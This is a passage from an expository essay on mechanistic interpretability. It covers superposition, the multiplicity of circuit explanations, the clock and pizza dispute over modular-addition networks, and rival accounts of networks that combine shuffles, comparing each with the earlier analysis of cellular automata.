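Knowing each part's role still doesn't show how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a motor region, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Both interventions were needed to show that each side could hold the plan and restore the other.

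Finally, researchers should check what stays the same across training runs and conditions, and reconsider their first choice if something else is more stable. For instance, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features but similar groups of directions.

These principles would have prevented some mistakes in this field, including the early claim that the checkerboard mattered from generation 13. But Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence is enough at each step, and they don't apply all the steps to any one network. Their scheme doesn't distinguish a 60 per cent match from a 95 per cent match. Scores from causal abstraction or compact proofs could provide the missing measure, if researchers decide in advance what score would count against the explanation.

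## What made the automata explainable that networks lack?

The particle method relied on six properties of the evolved automata. Networks have some of them, but seldom all in the same network.

| Property of the automata | Why it helped | Nearest counterpart in networks |
|---|---|---|
| The same rule at every cell and step | A kind of boundary behaves the same way everywhere | Convolutional networks reuse weights across an image, and recurrent networks across time |
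| Each cell reads only nearby cells | Influence has a speed limit, so causes are easy to trace | Convolutional networks |
| Cells have two states | Domains have an exact definition | None, unless researchers sort activations into classes |
| One known task | The group knew what the particles had to settle | Small networks trained on one task |
| The answer fills the row | Partial answers are visible along the way | The residual stream of a transformer, in part |
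| Structures last for many steps | There is time to follow them | Recurrent networks |

A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but each layer has its own weights, as does each neuron within a layer, so working out what one neuron does explains only that neuron. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image, so a description of one filter holds for the whole image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts how Zeiler and Fergus inspected such a network in 2014 and found that early filters detected edges and later ones more complex patterns. But each layer has different filters, so a pattern that survives one layer may not last as a domain does in an automaton.

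Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, as do looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. But any unit in a standard recurrent network can take input from any other, so there are no neighbourhoods. Attention likewise lets a token in a transformer use information from any earlier token within a single layer. In a convolutional network with filters three pixels wide, influence spreads one pixel per layer if the layers don't shrink the image, so light cones can still be defined. Of the networks discussed here, only neural cellular automata combine local influence with one rule at every place and step.

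Continuous activations are not always an obstacle. In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and colleagues extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, and the same survey compares present-day circuit discovery with that work. The lack of a single known task is harder to overcome. The group could ask how each particle helped determine the majority, but a language model uses the same weights for a vast range of tasks.

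Every row of rule A also has the same format as the answer, so a spreading block of 1s is a partial result that anyone can see. Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so researchers can apply the final read-out to an earlier layer and see what the network would predict if it stopped there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this technique, called the logit lens. The lens shows the prediction at that layer but not how the network reached it. Networks also have fewer steps to watch. Rule A takes 81 steps on average to settle, whereas the addition network that Nanda and colleagues explained has a single layer.

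### Many features in the same neurons

Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. A small example has three features and two neurons:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Z | −0.5 | −0.87 |

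The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adding the results. If only X is active, this gives 1 for X and −0.5 for Y and Z. A unit that sets negative values to zero then leaves only X. If X and Y are both active, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and X and Y each read as 0.5, half the correct value. The scheme works well only when the features rarely occur together.

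Neither neuron has its own meaning here, since neuron 1 responds to all three features. Sawant and Krejčí point out that analysing raw activations neuron by neuron is therefore misleading.

Superposition also leaves a network with no obvious background to filter out. The domain filter works on rule A because each stretch of a condensed row belongs to only one domain. When features overlap in the same neurons, subtracting one leaves a mixture of the others. The closest thing to a background is that most features are absent most of the time, which sparse autoencoders exploit. But they have to learn the features from data, whereas the group could check a proposed domain against the rule table.

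Among the automata, the GP rule came closest to superposition because its patterns can occupy the same stretch of the row. It also had the most misleading particle catalogue.

### How many explanations fit one network?

If two incompatible explanations pass the same test, the test can't show which is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

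They first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to treat every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates agreed with the activations. There were about 536 ways per sub-network, or 45,543 in all. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, the swaps used in causal abstraction. Both formulas passed perfectly, with 159 placements between them.

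The details of a similar network show where some of the ambiguity comes from. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. To treat it as a gate, somebody has to choose a cut-off above which its activity counts as 1:

| Cut-off | When the neuron counts as 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.003 | unless both inputs are 1 | NAND |
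| 0.321 | only if both inputs are 0 | NOR |

A second neuron can also be read as computing either NAND or NOR, depending on the cut-off chosen for its activation. XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so the activations fit both the account in which the first neuron computes NAND and the second NOR, and the account in which they are swapped. This problem doesn't arise in an automaton with two cell states, because there is no cut-off to choose.

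The totals overstate how many truly different explanations there are. Two of the readings listed for this network differ only in what the last gate outputs when both its inputs are 0, which never happens when the network runs normally. Swapping in activations from two different runs could create that combination and show which reading is wrong. But the 159 placements had already passed swap tests, so better testing would remove only part of the ambiguity.

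Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

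One reply they consider is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions. Another is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in their experiments size didn't single out one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation because it needs one extra neuron. They also suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for the parts it leaves out.

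The problem seems to extend beyond toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds several circuits for one behaviour in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, although, as the title indicates, different circuits can carry out the same mechanism. If so, part of the disagreement is about which components to list rather than how the network works. Even that disagreement matters when someone has to submit an explanation as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuit-level evidence changes when analysts make different but defensible choices.

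### Comparing two networks without explaining either

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks work alike without explaining how either works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so their method makes a sample. It alters parts of each network that don't affect the behaviour, which gives variants that should still work the same way. It then checks whether a network's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other, in both directions. If the two networks work alike, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score is

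1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s counts how often a network was closer to its own variant, with two comparisons per round. If that happens every time, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If it happens half the time, s/n is 1 and the score is 1.

The method was tested on six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. Each program was turned into 100 different transformers. Networks built from the same program had high similarity scores, different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting programs scored only 0.01 against the duplicate-finding ones. The score can therefore also show partial similarity.

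Sun and Toneva also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia family. The average score between the two families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Some pairs of one Pythia and one GPT-2 model scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

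The method doesn't require a full explanation, but its users still have to know which parts don't matter. For the language models, that knowledge came from circuits that earlier researchers had found.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can disagree about even a tiny network, such as one trained to add with remainders. After Nanda and colleagues described the clock method, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on sums modulo 59 and reported a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The clock method adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. The pizza method takes the point midway between the two numbers, which requires only addition.

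On an ordinary twelve-hour clock, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre towards 3. For 7 + 11, which also comes to 6 after going round, the midpoint lies on the same line but towards 9. Each possible answer has a line of its own, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to, as if choosing a slice of pizza. The score for an answer c is

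|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The clock method gives only the second factor. The first factor shrinks as the two numbers move apart. On the twelve-hour clock, it is 1 for 3 + 3, one half for 1 + 5, and zero for 1 + 7. In the last case, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles. A pizza network was right on 32.8 per cent of sums with one circle left in place, and on 91.4 per cent with three.

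Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart. With the first, they checked whether the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as they should if the network averages them. With the second, they scored how much the strength of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all).

| | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
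|---|---|---|
| Symmetry between the inputs | 99% | 33% |
| Independence from their difference | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Method according to Zhong and colleagues | pizza | clock |

A good fit to one formula is weaker evidence. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that the clock formula's terms account for 81 per cent of the variation in artificial pizza outputs, and the pizza formula's terms account for 81 per cent in artificial clock outputs. One therefore has to measure how much the second formula adds to the first.

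Zhong and colleagues also varied attention gradually between constant and ordinary. The networks shifted from one method to the other, and some apparently mixed the two. This seemed to contradict the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If tiny networks could learn unrelated methods for the same sum, there would be little hope of finding general mechanisms in large ones.

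Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two of the original networks along with hundreds of new ones. Instead of looking at outputs or single neurons, they grouped all the neurons that use the same frequency. Before its activation function, each neuron computes roughly

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed offsets. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron of a group, this becomes

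(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The inputs then appear only in the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the whole group represents a flat disc, the pizza. The researchers found this disc in the network that Zhong and colleagues had called a clock, where two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in a group. Across 703 newly trained networks of four designs, the two kinds of attention gave almost the same distribution of offsets. The researchers conclude that the clock representation is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

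A design that feeds the two numbers in separately has unequal offsets and needs four dimensions, in which it forms a doughnut-shaped surface called a torus. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two as members of one family. They might well count as different under Sun and Toneva's measure, though, because a linear map can turn the torus into the disc but can't recover the torus from it.

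The new evidence is compatible with the measured differences in the outputs, because two networks can start from the same disc and then process it differently. The finding is strongest for the first stage of the calculation, where the two methods were supposed to diverge.

Earlier in 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* had proposed a more general description of all these networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each clue fits several numbers, but only 10 fits both. A prime such as 59 has no such divisors, so neurons respond instead to runs of neighbouring numbers on circles with different spacings, and the right answer is the number that fits all the circles. The account predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the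 logarithm of the modulus, and it did in clock, pizza and plain networks. The account does not specify exactly how a network computes each clue, so networks that fit it can still differ in their details.

### Networks that combine shuffles

Another dispute concerns networks that learn to combine two shuffles of five objects. The order matters, since doing shuffle a before b can give a different result from doing b before a. With 120 possible shuffles, there are 14,400 ordered pairs. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40 per cent of the pairs and has to predict the results of the rest.

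In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such networks generalise the clock method. A number on a clock corresponds to a rotation, and a shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection in several dimensions, which a matrix can describe. On their account, the network stores these matrices, multiplies the two for its inputs, and picks the answer whose matrix matches the product. They had four kinds of evidence:

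- The outputs correlated with the values that the matrices predict.
- The input and output weights seemed to store the matrices.
- The neurons seemed to multiply them.
- Ablations showed that the circuit accounted for most of the network's performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion, proposing that neurons check where single objects end up. Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves that object to some place j, and the second moves whatever is in some place k to place 5. The object reaches place 5 only if j and k are the same. The neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracts the value for j from the value for k. A result of zero means the object reaches place 5. Twenty-five such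 tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify any shuffle. The shuffles that pass such a test form a coset, hence the paper's title.

Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. A network that counts how many tests two shuffles pass together also produces outputs that correlate with the matrices. Stander and colleagues could not find stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, which tracks only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. But over 99.2 per cent of neurons in 228 networks grouped the shuffles by coset to some degree, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

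The interventions gave clearer evidence:

| Change to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's signal | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace the activation function with absolute value | 100% |

The last change, replacing the usual activation function with absolute value, gives the strongest evidence. The usual function turns negative values into zero, so a neuron does not respond to mismatches that give a negative result, and the network needs other neurons to detect them. With absolute value, a single neuron responds to every mismatch. If the coset account is right, the network should then work better than it did after training, whereas the matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement. The loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

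The coset account was also incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the networks use small sets of vectors, and that the matrices only rearrange the vectors within each set. With four objects, for example, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and every shuffle of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. The matrices in the first account and the groupings in the second therefore describe the same structure.

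They tested this by turning each explanation into a compact proof of accuracy. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on five objects, and the proof ran three times faster than trying every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The rest of the networks still lack a strong guarantee, perhaps because the new explanation is incomplete or the bounds are too loose.

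### The parallel with the GKL and GP rules

The clock and pizza networks resemble the GKL and GP rules, which are closely related even though their lists of domains don't show it. The networks' outputs were misleading, but the activity of whole groups of neurons showed how similar the networks were.

The relationship is much easier to establish for the automata because a rule table has a standard order, so anyone can compare two tables entry by entry. A network's weights have no such order, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the computation. The case for the clock and pizza networks therefore rests on fitted formulas and on statistics from hundreds of training runs.

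Closely related solutions can also perform differently. The GKL and GP rules differ on long rows, and the pizza network fails on more sums than the clock network when researchers reduce both to three circles. Researchers need the details that a shared description leaves out to predict errors like these.
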